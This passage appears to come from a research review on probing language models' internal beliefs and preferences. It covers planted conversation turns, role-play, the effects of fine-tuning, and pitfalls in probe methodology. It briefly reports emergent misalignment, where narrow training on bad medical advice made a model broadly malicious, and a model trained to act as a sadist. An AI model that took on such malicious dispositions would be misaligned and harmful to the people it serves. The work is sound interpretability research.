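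Studies of factual beliefs have produced both of these patterns. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. One method put up to 32 first-person questions and answers in the context, which is similar to planting a series of turns. Like a system prompt and ordinary fine-tuning, this method changed what the models said but had little effect on the output of a probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones.

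Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a historical figure raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. When challenged, the model defended 14 per cent of those beliefs. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, makes a model malicious more generally. It raised the score of false claims about historical evils by 0.28, and the model defended 56 per cent of the false claims in the test.

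Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a conversation could change both a model's answers and a probe's readings. They replayed conversations that Gemma 3 27B had not written, including one in which the assistant discussed its own consciousness. Gemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about that topic fell from 86 to 36 per cent, and the readings from a probe for factual answers reversed on those questions. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent and the readings stayed roughly the same. A conversation that Gemma had taken part in had a similar effect.

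Stories on related themes changed the readings much less, even though they also appeared as the assistant's replies. So the role label and the topic were not enough to produce the full effect, although the stories and conversations also differed in wording. In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth with the side that Gemma was playing. This fits the idea that the context selects a role. If Gemma had inferred its view from the whole transcript, we might expect the readings to settle in between, unless the latest turn counted for far more than the rest.

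The two studies used different models, topics and conversations, so it is unclear why the truth probe barely moved in one and reversed in the other. *Believe It or Not* (2025) adds to the disagreement, because on its probe, false claims introduced by prompts or by training on documents resembled true claims more than false ones. Preferences may behave differently, because a character can want different things without believing different facts. Gilg et al. and Lampinen et al. both used Gemma 3 27B, so an experimenter could test this by replaying planted conversations to that model and using a probe for preferences instead of facts.

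### When to take the reading

Asking a model about a preference can change the activations that the probe reads. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, including interest and wellbeing, in eight models. They generated 100 conversations with each model and asked it to rate each state from 0 to 9 after every turn. The rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the conversation's real next message. A question about the length of the model's previous reply shifted it just as much.

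The ratings were more closely related to probe readings taken after the question than to those taken before it. In cases with a significant positive relationship, the earlier reading explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings on average, and the later one explained 13.6 per cent. An experimenter who read the probe only after asking could therefore mistake a state that the question had helped to create for one that the model already had. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection to studies that ask a model about an earlier secret choice and treat a change in its answer as a change in what it believed before the question.

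The experimenter should take both readings at the same position, after the same user message and before asking for a statement or a choice. That message has to contain the options, so its wording will have some effect, but the effect will be the same with and without the planted turn. The software should also process each edited conversation from the beginning, because reusing the cache could carry over a state that isn't in the visible text. Berg and Kaiser (2026) found in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* that such differences changed choices in five of seven open models.

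An unchanged probe reading is informative only if the probe could have detected a change. The experimenter can check this with an instruction that reliably changes the model's choices, such as the one about adoring cheese. If the reading changes after the instruction but not after the planted turn, that is stronger evidence that the planted turn didn't affect what the probe measures. An equivalence test can then set its margin at a small fraction of the instruction's effect.

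### Ways the probe can mislead

A probe may be detecting the topic or wording of the conversation. A planted turn about blockbusters adds words about popularity and entertainment, which could change the probe's output even if the model's evaluation has not changed. The experimenter should therefore run the whole edited conversation through the text encoder, as Gilg and colleagues did with their persona prompts, and compare the resulting shift with the probe's. Planting the same words in a neutral passage provides another check.

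A probe's apparent accuracy can also fall sharply under better controls. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) first reported that a linear probe was 84.5 per cent accurate at identifying which of two replies a person preferred. Kirin later revised the figure to about 61 per cent and warned that tests on pairs can overstate a probe's performance. The probe predicted people's preferences, not the model's, but probes for a model's preferences are tested in similar ways.

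Agreement between a probe and a model's statements means little if the researcher trained the probe on statements of the same kind. A probe trained on a model's ratings of how much it likes each task may predict later ratings well, even if the ratings have little to do with which tasks the model chooses. Training on forced answers to "which would you prefer?" is only slightly better, because those answers are also statements. Choices between tasks that the model then carries out depend less on how it describes itself. The researcher also should not retrain the probe on answers given after the planted turn, because the probe would then learn to track the change it is meant to check.

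A fixed probe may not work in conversations unlike its training data. Lampinen and colleagues trained one probe only on questions without earlier turns, then told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's readings for true and false answers switched. They got a more robust probe by adding opposite-day conversations to the training data and labelling the answers according to the facts. They could label the answers this way because the facts were the same in both settings, but an experimenter studying preferences doesn't know whether the correct label has changed.

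Fine-tuning can also make a probe fail. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave as a sadist, then tried to predict the sadistic model's utilities with a probe trained on the original assistant's activations. The correlation was −0.10, compared with 0.71 for a probe trained on the sadistic model's own activations. An experimenter who trains a preference into a model therefore needs to train a new probe too.

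A more varied training set may help the probe work after planted turns. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, its average correlation with the utilities of new personas rose from 0.49 to 0.71. The experimenter could likewise include many conversation histories on unrelated subjects and fit utilities to the choices the model makes after each. Before the main test, the experimenter should check that the probe still predicts choices between options unrelated to the planted turn.
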